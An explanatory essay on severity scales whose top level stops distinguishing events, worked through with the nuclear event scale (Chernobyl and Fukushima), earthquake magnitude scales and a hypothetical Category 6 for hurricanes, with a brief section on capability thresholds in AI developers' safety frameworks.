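# Severity scales whose top level cannot tell events apart, and how AI frameworks should define their upper levels

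## What it means for a severity scale to saturate

A severity scale sorts events by size or harm and gives each one a number or a named level. Examples are the Richter scale for earthquakes, the Saffir–Simpson scale for hurricanes and the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) for nuclear accidents. A scale saturates when larger events stop getting higher ratings above a certain size. The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 share the highest INES level, although Chernobyl released several times more radioactive material. AI developers now publish their own levels for what their models can do, and they wrote some of those levels before any model had reached them.

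A rating is useful because it is short. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* describes the scale, INES, as a tool for promptly communicating how serious an event is to governments, the nuclear industry, the press and the public. INES has seven levels, with "incidents" at 1 to 3 and "accidents" at 4 to 7. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which introduced INES in 1990 with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, encourages its member states to share information about any event rated level 2 or above. Most people who rely on a rating never see the measurements behind it, so two events with the same rating look equally serious to them.

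### Why many scales go up in tens

Hazards vary enormously in size. The largest ground motions that instruments can measure are up to billions of times larger than the smallest, according to *Magnitude and Intensity* by the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network (PNSN). Charles Richter faced this problem at the California Institute of Technology when he wanted one scale for both everyday Californian tremors and the great San Francisco earthquakes. His colleague Beno Gutenberg suggested a logarithmic plot, as Dave Roos recounts on History.com.

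A base-10 logarithm is the power to which ten must be raised to give a number, so the logarithm of 10 is 1, of 100 is 2, and of 1,000 is 3. Each step up a logarithmic scale therefore multiplies the quantity by ten, and a wide range fits into a few steps. Bormann and Saul (2009), in *Earthquake Magnitude*, give the range of magnitudes monitored by instruments as roughly −2 to just under 10. That range covers ruptures from a few millimetres to more than 1,000 kilometres long, and about twenty powers of ten in energy.

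A tenfold step can mean different things on different scales, and even within one scale. One step on the Richter scale means ten times the wave amplitude on the seismograph but about 31 times the energy, according to Bellis, in *Charles Richter, Inventor of the Richter Magnitude Scale*. For INES, the IAEA claims only that severity is about ten times greater at each level. The Saffir–Simpson scale does not use tenfold steps. *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024) lists Categories 1 to 4 as bands of wind speed some 7 to 12 metres per second wide, and Category 5 as everything above 70 metres per second. Logarithmic steps delay saturation, since each extra level extends the scale's range tenfold, but they do not rule it out.

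### When the categories run out

Suppose a port authority rates chemical spills from 1 to 5. Level 1 starts at 1 tonne, level 2 at 10 tonnes, and so on by tens up to level 5, which starts at 10,000 tonnes and has no upper limit. For a spill of *s* tonnes, the level that its size would earn is

earned level = 1 + log₁₀(*s*), rounded down,

and the rating that the authority publishes is

rating = the smaller of 5 and the earned level.

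The authority rates a spill of 300 tonnes a 3 and a spill of 20,000 tonnes a 5. A spill of 3 million tonnes would rate a 7, but the scale is capped at 5, so the authority publishes a 5. The two biggest spills in the port's history now have the same rating, although one was 150 times the size of the other.

Spills also tie at lower levels, but those ties matter much less. Spills of 110 and 900 tonnes both get a 3, but two spills at level 3 can never differ by more than a factor of ten, because a larger spill would be rated 4. Level 5 has no upper limit, so two spills rated 5 can differ by any amount. Ties at the lower levels are an ordinary result of rounding, and only ties at the top level count as saturation.

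The port authority has lost very little information, though, because its files still record the tonnage of every spill. If it added levels 6 and 7 next year, a clerk could re-rate the old spills in an afternoon. But people who see only the rating can't tell the two spills apart, and any rule based on the rating, such as "call the national coast guard at level 5", treats them the same.

### When the instrument stops responding

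A scale with no top level can also saturate. Suppose a laboratory rates radioactive sources by the base-10 logarithm of the number of particles a detector counts each second. The formula sets no upper limit on the rating, but the detector registers nothing for 100 microseconds after each particle. It can therefore count at most 10,000 particles per second, so no source can be rated above 4.

If the display shows *m* counts in a second, the detector has spent 0.0001 × *m* of that second recovering. It has therefore caught only the fraction 1 − 0.0001*m* of the *n* particles that arrived, so *m* = *n*(1 − 0.0001*m*). Solving for *m* gives

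*m* = *n* / (1 + 0.0001*n*).

However large *n* becomes, *m* stays below 10,000.

| Particles arriving per second | Count on the display | Rating from the display | Rating the source has earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 909 | 2.96 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3.70 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 3.96 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 3.996 | 6 |

Between the last two rows, the source becomes ten times stronger, but its rating rises by less than 0.04. The rating never reaches 4, and the fault isn't visible on the display because 9,901 looks like an ordinary reading. Adding a level at 5 or 6 would not help, because no source would ever reach it, so the laboratory needs another detector.

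Seismologists know this failure well and use "saturation" only for it. Bormann and Saul define it as the underestimation of magnitude when an earthquake's rupture lasts much longer than the period of the seismic waves being measured. Several older magnitude scales use waves with fairly short periods, often between 1 and 20 seconds. Past a certain size, larger earthquakes mainly produce stronger waves at longer periods, so these scales underestimate them. Scales that use shorter periods start to saturate at smaller earthquake sizes. Bormann and Saul also mention a cruder version in analog seismographs, whose traces often ran off the scale in strong nearby earthquakes, leaving no maximum to measure.

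Asking whether anyone still knows which event was larger usually helps to tell the two failures apart. At the port someone does, so the problem is the categories, but at the laboratory nobody does until a second instrument gives a different reading from the first. A scale can also have both problems at once. Adding levels then exposes the weakness of the instrument, and a better instrument measures sizes for which the scale has no level.

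### Two meanings of "open-ended"

The literature uses "open-ended" in two opposite senses, which causes confusion. Wehner and Kossin call the Saffir–Simpson scale open-ended because its last category has no upper limit, so storms with winds of 71 and 95 metres per second are both Category 5. They consider this a defect that leads people to underestimate risk.

*Charles F. Richter; an interview* (Spall, 1980) records that Richter was glad the press had begun to write of "the open-ended Richter scale". People kept assuming that the scale ran from 1 to 10, and he kept having to correct them. He explained that magnitude numbers come from a seismograph record with "no implied ceiling". The largest earthquakes had reached about 9, but he attributed that to a limit in the Earth, not in the scale. *Magnitude and intensity* (1982), an article in the US Geological Survey magazine *Earthquake Information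 Bulletin*, notes that the scale is open at the bottom too. Sensitive modern instruments record earthquakes with negative magnitudes.

An open-ended top category, such as hurricane Category 5, has a lower limit but no upper limit. It causes a scale to saturate because events in that category can grow indefinitely without changing their rating. One proposed solution is an unbounded scale, a numerical scale with no highest value, on which the rating can grow with the event.

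A scale with no upper bound can still saturate. The laboratory's scale was unbounded, yet its ratings stopped rising just short of 4. Richter's original scale for southern California also has no highest number, but Bormann and Saul note that the largest values anyone has determined with it are around seven, because it relies on short-period waves.

### Magnitude and intensity

Magnitude is an earthquake's size at its source, while intensity is its effect at a given place. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Earthquakes*, explains that an earthquake has one magnitude, wherever the seismograph is, but many intensities, because the shaking differs from town to town. Agencies often report slightly different magnitudes for the same earthquake because their methods differ, not because of where they are. Seismologists compute magnitude from instrument records and judge intensity from what people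 can observe, such as rattling doors, broken dishes and cracked plaster.

In the Spall interview, Richter compared magnitude to the power of a radio station in kilowatts, and intensity to the strength of the signal on a receiver in one particular house. The signal generally weakens with distance, but it also depends on its path and on local conditions.

Earthquake intensity scales have a top level because stronger shaking cannot do more to a town's buildings once they have all collapsed. The USGS gives X as the highest value on the Modified Mercalli scale, which the United States uses today, and an older version that Roos describes ended at XII, "total destruction". An earthquake's size at its source has no such limit short of what physics allows. Two events with the same top rating may therefore be a failure of the scale or an accurate report, depending on what the scale is supposed to rank.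 A tie between winds of 71 and 95 metres per second is a failure if the scale ranks wind speed, but not if it ranks damage to houses and both winds flatten every house.

Scales are often unclear about whether they measure an event's magnitude or its effects. Hurricane researchers use "intensity" for a storm's peak wind, which is a property of the storm itself and so closer to a magnitude. INES combines the two in a single rating. The IAEA considers an event's effects on people and the environment alongside the state of the facility's radiological barriers and layers of backup protection.

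### Levels for AI models, and the possible responses

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking what its AI models can do to the safeguards it will apply. A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers stronger safeguards, for example the ability to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. The research group METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the number more than doubled during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A capability threshold describes the model and not the damage, so it belongs on the magnitude side of the distinction above, but it rarely has a unit like tonnes or metres per second. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier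 AI Frameworks* (2026) that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave room for developers' own judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the fuller frameworks five large developers had recently published or updated sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. The instruments here are tests, and like other instruments they can stop responding. A model that passes nearly all of a test has reached its evaluation ceiling, and further improvement no longer shows in the score.

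People responsible for a saturated scale can leave the last category alone, as Robert Simpson, co-inventor of the hurricane scale, wished to do; *Cat 6 hurricanes have arrived* quotes him arguing that Category 5 winds already do serious damage to any building, however well engineered. They can add a level, as in Wehner and Kossin's hypothetical Category 6 for winds above 86 metres per second. Or they can adopt an unbounded scale, as seismologists did with moment magnitude, which is based on the area of the fault that broke and the distance it slipped, and which in theory does not saturate. If the instrument is at fault, they can also look for a better one. People writing AI frameworks must also decide when to define the upper levels. They can wait until models come close to a level, or define it before any event or system has reached it.

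## Chernobyl, Fukushima and the highest level of the nuclear event scale

Chernobyl and Fukushima share a rating because the scale has no higher category, as with the port's two largest chemical spills. Government agencies have estimated the size of both nuclear releases, but the scale's published categories don't distinguish them.

### How an event gets its level

Under the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), officials rate an event in three areas and publish the highest rating. "Defence in depth" covers failures of safety systems that caused no actual harm. Because these failures only made an accident more likely, they can rate no higher than 3. "Radiological barriers and controls" covers damage and contamination inside a major facility, such as melted fuel, and stops at 5. "People and the environment" covers radiation doses and releases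 of radioactive material, and is the only area that reaches 6 and 7.

One of the manual's worked examples, which closely follows the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, shows the effect of these caps. More than 10 percent of the fuel melted, but the containment held, and nobody off site could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts, a dose that rates 0. The manual rates the event 5 because more than "a few per cent" of the core melted. A reactor that melted completely behind an intact containment would also rate 5.

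For large accidents, the rating for people and the environment depends on how much radioactive material escaped. The IAEA chose this over the doses people received because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe accident, and a rating based on dose would make the accident look minor. The scale also has dose criteria as a fallback, but only up to level 6, the rating for a few tens of fatal exposures. By those criteria alone, Chernobyl, with about 30 early deaths, would be a 5 or a 6.

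Accidents release different mixtures of isotopes, and a given amount of one can do far more harm than the same amount of another. INES therefore uses radiological equivalence: it expresses the whole release as the amount of iodine-131 that would give the same dose. For the isotopes that matter most here, the sum is

*R* = iodine-131 + 40 × caesium-137 + 20 × strontium-90,

with every quantity in terabecquerels (TBq). One terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. The multipliers for a release to the atmosphere run from 0.02 for tritium to 10,000 for plutonium-239, and noble gases count as zero. Caesium-137 weighs so much more than iodine-131 largely because it lasts. Half of it remains after 30 years, while iodine-131 halves every eight days. The IAEA calls the choice of iodine as the yardstick "somewhat arbitrary", and explains that it is usually one of the more significant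 isotopes in a release from a nuclear power plant.

The official definitions of the levels are deliberately loose, because early estimates of a release are rough and the IAEA thought precise limits would be inappropriate. Level 6, for example, is a release "of the order of thousands to tens of thousands" of terabecquerels (TBq). To help countries rate events consistently, a footnote suggests boundaries of about 500 TBq between levels 4 and 5, 5,000 between 5 and 6, and 50,000 between 6 and 7. Level 7 has no upper limit.

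One example in the manual is a reactor fire, evidently the one at Windscale in Britain in 1957, that released 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137. Multiplying the caesium by 40 gives 800 to 1,600 TBq, and adding the iodine brings the total to between 1,300 and 2,300 TBq, which is level 5. The caesium supplied more than half of the total, although its activity was about a twentieth of the iodine's.

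### A scale built around Chernobyl

Experts developed INES within four years of Chernobyl. According to the IAEA, one of their key considerations was to keep less severe and more localised events clearly separate from that accident. They put Chernobyl at 7, Three Mile Island at 5 and a single death from radiation at 4. They didn't need a level 8 for this purpose, because they were working downwards from the worst accident they knew.

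The lower limit of level 7, however, is far below the release from Chernobyl, the accident the level was supposed to set apart. The manual's example for level 7, plainly Chernobyl, gives a release of 1.8 million TBq of iodine-131, 85,000 TBq of caesium and 10,000 TBq of strontium-90. In iodine-131 equivalent, the caesium counts as 3.4 million TBq and the strontium as 200,000 TBq, so the total is 5.4 million TBq, or 108 times the lower limit. An accident with slightly less than 1 percent of Chernobyl's release therefore gets the same rating.

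After this sum, the IAEA notes that other isotopes would have been present but that there is "no need to include them", because the total is already enough for level 7. That is sensible advice for a capped scale, since including them could not change the rating. But officials who need only the rating have no reason to finish the sum, so the record, like the rating, can fail to show how large the release was.

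Level 7 corresponds to the release of a large fraction of a power reactor's core. Because a reactor cannot release more than it holds, there is a limit to how far an accident at one reactor could exceed Chernobyl. But this limit does not help distinguish accidents with releases between 1 and 100 percent of Chernobyl's, and it does not hold for a site where several reactors fail together.

### Fukushima goes from 5 to 7

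On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Batteries kept some systems running for about eight hours, and then the reactors lost cooling. *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011) lists the ratings that followed. On 13 March the Japan Atomic Energy Agency put unit 1 at level 4. The next day the French nuclear safety authority argued for level 5 or 6. On 18 March the Japanese authorities rated units 1, 2 and 3 as three separate level 5 accidents, and unit 4 as a level 3 incident.

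A melted core alone could not be rated above Level 5, so a higher rating for Fukushima required an estimate of the release. A table in the IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) reconstructs what officials could have known in the first days. The loss of cooling was certain to rate 3 for defence in depth. Damage to the cores could have been rated anywhere from 0 to 5, because nobody could confirm whether they had melted, and the release anywhere from 0 to 7. The only accurate rating on that evidence was "between 3 and 7".

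The estimate came on 12 April. Dalton (2011), in *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*, reported that Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), put the release at 130 petabecquerels (PBq) of iodine-131 and 6.1 PBq of caesium-137. A petabecquerel is 1,000 TBq, so

*R* = 130,000 + 40 × 6,100 = 374,000 TBq.

The estimated release from Fukushima was more than seven times the lower limit of level 7. NISA provisionally raised the accident's rating from 5 to 7 and said the release was about 10 percent of Chernobyl's.

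NISA also merged the accidents at units 1, 2 and 3 into a single event with one rating, and some coverage gave this as one reason for the higher level. The merger doesn't appear to have affected the level. If the three reactors released 374,000 TBq between them, at least one released a third of that or more, and a third is about 125,000 TBq, which is level 7 by itself.

The timing of the new rating caused most of the confusion. The jump from 5 to 7 made people ask whether the accident was getting worse, but the new rating reflected material that had already escaped. Merrifield thought the authorities should have issued a higher rating a week or two earlier, and called the announcement a "lagging indicator".

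### Where levels 8 and 9 would fall

The IAEA's suggested boundaries rise by a factor of ten each time, so extending them takes no new assumptions. Level 8 would start at 500,000 TBq and level 9 at 5 million. For a release of *R* terabecquerels, the extended level is

level = 7 + log₁₀(*R* / 50,000), rounded down.

NISA's April figure for Fukushima gives level 7, but a later estimate gives level 8. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2016), in *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, cites 770 PBq (770,000 TBq), about double the April figure, from the Japanese government's report to an IAEA conference in June 2011. The ministry lists Chernobyl at 5,200 PBq. This equals the sum in the IAEA's worked example without the strontium, so it is the fairer figure to compare with NISA's estimate for Fukushima, which counted only iodine and caesium.

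| Event | Iodine-131 equivalent (TBq) | Level on INES | Level if the tenfold steps continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fire, as at Windscale, 1957 | 1,300–2,300 | 5 | 5 |
| Explosion of a waste tank, as at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, 1957 | 20,500 | 6 | 6 |
| Fukushima, estimate of April 2011 | 374,000 | 7 | 7 |
| Fukushima, estimate of June 2011 | 770,000 | 7 | 8 |
| Chernobyl | 5,200,000 | 7 | 9 |

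By these figures, Chernobyl's release was about 14 times Fukushima's on the April estimate and about 7 times on the June one. An extended scale would put the two accidents two levels apart on the April estimate and one level apart on the June one.

The gap between the two accidents is more certain than the level of either one. Chernobyl exceeds the lower limit of level 9 by only 4 percent, and no one can measure a release from a burning reactor that precisely, so it could as easily be a high 8. Fukushima's level depends on which estimate is used. Doubling an estimate is a modest revision for a quantity like this, but it moves the event up a level roughly 30 percent of the time, because each level spans a factor of ten and log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3.

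An open-ended top category avoids this problem. When Japan's estimate of the radioactive release doubled between April and June, the published rating stayed at 7. With a level 8 available, the authorities would have had to raise the rating a third time, three months into the crisis, because of a better calculation rather than anything new at the plant. The public had already misread one such change. More levels at the top would have shown that Chernobyl was larger, but they would also have required another revision.

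### Deaths and evacuations

The human consequences differed too. The explosion and acute radiation at Chernobyl killed about 30 people. Estimates of later deaths range from about 4,000 to more than 16,000 and are disputed. At Fukushima nobody died of acute radiation sickness. In 2018 the Japanese government attributed one plant worker's death from cancer to radiation, and the evacuation is thought to have caused about 50 deaths. Soviet authorities closed off the area within 30 kilometres of the Chernobyl plant, while Japanese authorities closed off the area within 20 kilometres of Fukushima.

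The size of the release explains only part of this. Merrifield writes that the graphite fire at Chernobyl carried debris into the jet stream, which spread it over a much larger area, and that people nearby kept eating contaminated food. He also writes that residents stayed for days after the accident, although Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, the nearest town, the next day. In Japan, the authorities evacuated people promptly and stopped the sale of contaminated milk and spinach, and much of the material went out over the Pacific.

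INES is designed to exclude most of these differences. Its top levels measure something like an earthquake's magnitude rather than its intensity. The IAEA's suggested answers for officials facing the press explain that two level 7 accidents can have very different consequences because ratings of 6 and 7 depend only on the amount of radioactive material released, not on the wind, the population nearby or the success of protective measures.

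That reasonably explains why equal releases can do unequal harm, but these two releases were not equal, a point conceded in the same reply, which puts the threshold for level 7 "well below" both accidents. The two accidents might deserve different ratings if INES ranked damage, and they certainly do if it ranks releases. A better defence of the IAEA's choice is that informing the public promptly may not require ranking the worst disasters against each other.

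### Complaints about the rating

Merrifield had been a commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and by 2011 was an executive at Shaw, an engineering company with nuclear business, so he had some interest in the rating. He wrote that Japan's rating "may be too high" and that the IAEA might need to revisit its criteria. The rating was correct by the manual's boundaries. To bring Fukushima down to a 6, the IAEA would have had to raise the lower limit of level 7 to, say, 500,000 TBq. Level 6 would then have covered a hundredfold range instead of a tenfold one, and the June estimate would have put Fukushima back at 7 anyway. Merrifield's argument that the two accidents needed different ratings is sound, but it supports adding a level above 7 better than lowering Fukushima's rating.

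Two other critics cared less about the missing levels, and a level 8 would not have answered their complaints. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How can Fukushima crisis be rated as severe as Chernobyl?*, risk consultant David Ropeik said that the scale "doesn't trigger anything" and couldn't even categorise accidents precisely. He wanted to replace it with something that would tell people about conditions where they live, because comparing an accident with one decades earlier does not help anyone decide what to do that day. Olli Heinonen of Harvard's Belfer Center objected that nobody independently checked the data Japan was releasing. Another critic, David Smythe, proposed replacing the levels with an unbounded scale, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale.

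### What the IAEA changed

*INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications* (Dalton, 2012) reports on a speech by Denis Flory, the IAEA's deputy director-general for nuclear safety and security, at a conference on crisis communication in Madrid in May 2012. Flory made the admission quoted in the headline and announced extra guidance on using INES in severe accidents. He was speaking about INES as a means of communication, and nothing in Dalton's report suggests that he thought the scale had too few levels.

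The IAEA's guidance, published in October 2014, is mostly about what to say while an accident is still developing. Officials should publish a provisional rating, or a range, as soon as they have enough information. Once they know that a core has melted, but not how badly, the IAEA suggests saying that the rating is "at least" level 5. That wording would have helped in March 2011. The 5 announced for Fukushima sounded final, so the later 7 sounded as if the accident had got worse. "At least 5" would have warned people that the rating could rise. Because the scale stops at 7, even a final rating of 7 means "at least 7".

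The guidance also asks officials to rate events quickly and to make each provisional rating their best judgement of the final outcome, because the IAEA believes that frequent changes damage public confidence. These two aims conflict. The IAEA also warns about operators using INES ratings to measure their own performance. The more that depends on a rating, the more pressure there is to argue for a lower one, and officials can waste a lot of time on whether a trivial event is a 0 or a 1. Each new boundary between levels would create another possible dispute, although accidents near the top of the scale are so rare that disputes there would seldom arise.

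The IAEA made only partial progress towards independent checking. Flory said that an action plan of September 2011 had given the agency a mandate to analyse information about an accident and offer a prognosis, where before it had only relayed what countries told it. The country where the accident happens still sets the rating, and the 2014 guidance strongly recommends that other countries avoid "second guessing" it. In March 2011 the French regulator had second-guessed Japan's rating of 4 the day after it was announced, and the French estimate of 5 or 6 was closer to the eventual 7.

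The IAEA also rules out using a rating to decide on an evacuation or any other emergency measure, because officials rate events in hindsight and a rating leaves out factors such as the weather and road conditions. Under these rules, no emergency measure would depend on a proposed level 8.

Revision of the manual has been slow. In April 2018 more than 70 participants from 51 member states met to review a draft that took account of Fukushima. The IAEA (2018) described the changes as new terminology to match its safety standards, updated technical data behind the rating criteria, and a chapter on communicating with the public. It did not mention a level above 7, and no public record shows that the reviewers considered one. Nearly eight years later, the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), a directive approved that January, still tells staff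 to rate events by the 2008 edition and defines INES as a seven-level scale.

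## The case for adding a level: Category 6 hurricanes and coral heat alerts

Wehner and Kossin have defined a possible sixth category for hurricanes and listed the storms that would belong in it. A US government program has added levels to a coral heat alert scale whose top level could no longer tell events apart.

### How the hurricane scale came to stop at 5

When Robert Simpson became director of the US National Hurricane Center in 1967, he had trouble making warnings clear to the people who needed to leave. He wanted a graded scale of risk to help the Red Cross and emergency managers make decisions. Herbert Saffir, a consulting engineer, had just compiled a summary for the United Nations of the damage that winds of different strengths do to buildings. Simpson added storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, and they proposed the scale in 1971. In *The Saffir/Simpson Hurricane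 Scale*, a 1991 interview with Iacovelli, Simpson said that only relief agencies had the scale for a couple of years, until pressure on his successor led to its public release. Simpson thought the release was a little premature.

Forecasters assign a storm's category from its highest sustained wind, averaged over one minute at a height of 10 metres. The table condenses the damage descriptions in the National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*.

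| Category | Wind (mph) | Wind (m/s) | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | 33–42 | Some: roofs, shingles and gutters |
| 2 | 96–110 | 43–49 | Extensive: major damage to roofs and siding |
| 3 | 111–129 | 50–58 | Devastating: roof decking and gable ends may come off |
| 4 | 130–156 | 58–70 | Catastrophic: loss of most of the roof or some outer walls |
| 5 | 157 or more | 70 or more | Catastrophic: destruction of a high percentage of framed homes |

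The original scale also gave ranges of central pressure and storm surge for each category. According to Landsea's *How are Atlantic hurricanes ranked?*, forecasters stopped classifying storms by pressure in the 1990s. In February 2010, the National Weather Service's *New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season* (2010) announced a scale based on wind alone, which dropped the surge and flooding statements but kept the same wind ranges. Surge depends on a storm's size and forward speed and on the shape of the coast, as well as on wind. Hurricane Ike came ashore in Texas in 2008 as a Category 2 with a surge of 15 to 20 feet, while Charley, a Category 4, brought only 6 to 7 feet to Florida in 2004 (NOAA, 2010).

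The scale's designers gave Category 5 no upper limit because they thought stronger winds would make no practical difference. Wehner and Kossin trace this to an observation made when the scale came out, that the combined wind, surge and rain of a Category 5 storm would level any structure. If so, the 2010 change weakened the reason, because the scale now rates only wind. But the reason Simpson gave Iacovelli was about wind alone. He said six seconds of wind above 155 mph could blow out a building's windows or twist its stairwells and lift shafts, so anything stronger was "immaterial".

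The scale's own damage descriptions leave room for worse damage than Category 5 describes. The version printed with Simpson's interview lists "some complete building failures" for Category 5, and a stronger storm could bring down the rest. The climate scientist Michael Mann, in *Cat 6 hurricanes have arrived*, grants that Simpson may once have been right but points to newer buildings in places like southern Florida, built to withstand Category 5 winds. The difference between 160 and 195 mph matters for these buildings because one that survives the lower speed could still fail at the higher one.

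### What the open category hides

The pressure of wind on a wall grows with the square of its speed, and the power it carries grows with the cube:

pressure = ½ρ*v*²  and  power per square metre = ½ρ*v*³,

where ρ is the density of air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. The table compares the bottom of Category 4, the bottom of Category 5, the limit that Wehner and Kossin suggest for Category 5, and the peak winds of Hurricane Patricia, the strongest storm in the modern record.

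| Wind speed (m/s) | Pressure (kilopascals) | Power (kilowatts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 2.0 | 117 |
| 70 | 2.9 | 206 |
| 86 | 4.4 | 382 |
| 95 | 5.4 | 514 |

From the bottom to the top of Category 4, wind pressure rises by 46 percent and wind power by 76 percent. Between 70 and 86 m/s, they rise by 51 and 85 percent, so a Category 5 that ended at 86 m/s would be about as wide as Category 4 by both measures. The current Category 5 includes storms as strong as Patricia, which had 2.5 times the wind power of the weakest Category 5 storm.

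Damage seems to grow faster still. Wehner and Kossin call the growth exponential, though strictly it follows a power of the wind speed. Scientific American's *Hurricane Dorian Was Worthy of a Category 6 Rating* cites a National Hurricane Center rule that each category brings about four times the wind damage of the one below. The categories' lower limits rise by an average of 21 percent per step, so the rule implies that damage grows with roughly the seventh power of wind speed. A storm at 86 m/s would then do more than four times the damage of one at 70 m/s, and a storm with Patricia's peak winds would do more than nine times as much as the one at 70. The rule can't hold indefinitely, because wind can't do further damage to buildings it has already destroyed, and Simpson's argument is strongest at that point.

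### Where Category 6 would start, and what its authors wanted

Wehner and Kossin start their hypothetical Category 6 at 86 m/s (192 mph, or 167 knots), a threshold they extrapolated from the widening of the lower categories, according to Berkeley Lab, where Wehner works. Categories 2, 3 and 4 are 15, 19 and 27 mph wide, and the new Category 5 would be 36. Other extrapolations are just as reasonable. Category 5 starts at a speed 21 percent higher than Category 4 does, and repeating that increase would start Category 6 just under 190 mph. I-I Lin of National Taiwan University, who first called for a Category 6 with colleagues in 2014, starts it at 160 knots (184 mph) because most categories are about 20 knots wide. None of these thresholds marks a physical change in how storms or buildings behave. Wehner and Kossin's Category 6 would also have no upper limit, so the scale still could not distinguish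 among storms above 192 mph.

News coverage often described the paper as a call to change the official scale. The Associated Press reported, in a story WPTV ran as *Dial it up to Category 6*, that the two scientists "propose a sixth category". The full headline of Eos' *We’ve Already Seen Category 6 Hurricanes* ends "now scientists want to make it official". But Wehner and Kossin write that their results "are not meant to propose changes to this scale", and Kossin repeated this in Berkeley Lab's announcement. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *You’re gonna need a bigger number* reported this correctly. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's table defining the new category labels it "proposed".

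Wehner told Eos that he and his colleague wanted people to know that climate change is raising the risk of the most intense storms. They were not trying to highlight the danger of any approaching storm, which existing warnings already cover. For their purpose, Category 6 is a threshold for counting storms over the decades, and the two scientists could use it without official approval. An official Category 6 would have to be useful for more than counting, and the National Hurricane Center doubts that it would be. The center has no plans to add one.

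### Five storms in nine years

According to Mersereau's *345 km/h* (2026), only about 4 percent of recorded tropical cyclones have reached Category 5 strength. Wehner and Kossin counted 197 such storms from 1980 to 2021, half of them in the last 17 years of that period. Five, all in the last nine years, had winds above 86 m/s: Typhoon Haiyan (2013), Hurricane Patricia (2015) and Typhoons Meranti (2016), Goni (2020) and Surigae (2021). Haiyan killed more than 6,300 people in the Philippines.

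If five storms fell at random over 42 years, the chance of all five landing in the last nine would be about 1 in 2,200. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the count is sensitive to small changes in the recorded winds or the threshold. Agencies record peak winds in steps of 5 knots, and four of the five storms have a recorded peak of 170 knots (about 195 mph), just above the Category 6 threshold of 167 knots. A downward revision of one step would take any of the four out of Category 6, and a slightly lower threshold would have included older storms.

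The increase also appears with Lin's lower threshold. AGU's *Category ‘6’ tropical cyclone hot spots are growing* (2025) reports eight storms at that level in the 30 years from 1982 to 2011 and ten in the 11 years from 2013 to 2023, more than three times as many per year. Only the higher threshold yields no storms before 2013.

Older records list eight typhoons with Category 6 winds in the western Pacific between 1955 and 1966, which would make the recent group unremarkable. Wehner and Kossin reply that the methods of the time overestimated winds before 1973, and that none of the eight reaches Category 6 after a published correction. Mersereau also regards the wind speeds of storms like Nancy (1961) as unreliable. Wehner and Kossin concede that in an earlier study by Kossin, correcting the satellite data for 1982 to 2009 substantially reduced the upward trends among the strongest storms,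 and the trend at the 95th percentile was negative. They point out that all five of their storms came after that study's data ended.

All five storms were also in the Pacific. Forecasters officially use the Saffir–Simpson scale only for the Atlantic and the Pacific east of the International Date Line, so only Patricia would have officially been a Category 6, and it had weakened to a 4 by the time it reached Mexico. Kossin told the Associated Press that Pacific storms have more room to grow and less land to weaken them. He and Wehner expect Atlantic storms to become as intense, based on a theoretical limit to how strong a hurricane can get.

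### Potential intensity

Kerry Emanuel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology treats a hurricane as a heat engine. The storm takes in heat from the warm sea, mostly through evaporation, and sheds it in the cold air 14 to 16 kilometres up. Stronger wind evaporates more water, so the intake grows in proportion to the wind speed *v*. Friction against the sea surface uses up energy in proportion to *v*³. In a weak storm over warm water the intake is larger and the wind picks up, but friction grows faster and eventually matches it. Only part of the heat can become wind, and that part depends on the difference between the sea temperature *T*ₛ and the temperature at the storm's top, *T*₀. Setting intake equal to friction and dividing both sides by *v* gives

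*v*² ∝ *D* × (*T*ₛ − *T*₀) / *T*₀,

where *D* measures how much more heat and moisture the air near the surface can take up from the sea. The wind speed that solves this is the potential intensity, a theoretical maximum for the conditions at one place on one day. Forecasters can calculate it whether or not there is a storm.

Wehner and Kossin calculated potential intensity for every day from 1979 to 2019, using a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They left out seas within 10 degrees of the equator, where intense storms rarely form, and seas more than 40 degrees from it. The chance of potential intensity passing 86 m/s was 2.6 times as high in 1999–2018 as in 1979–1998.

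Wehner and Kossin compared climate models to find out whether people caused the rise. In the reconstruction, the number of days a year above the line grew by about 0.06 each year. Models that include the actual history of greenhouse gases and other influences gave 0.16, and models held at pre-industrial conditions gave 0.005. The pre-industrial trend is far smaller than the reconstructed one, which is good evidence against natural fluctuation as the cause. But the models with the full history gave more than double the reconstructed trend, so Wehner and Kossin projected the future more cautiously, by adding modelled changes to the reconstructed weather. At 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures, the risk rises by about half near the Philippines and doubles in the Gulf of Mexico. At 4 °C it doubles near the Philippines and triples in the Gulf.

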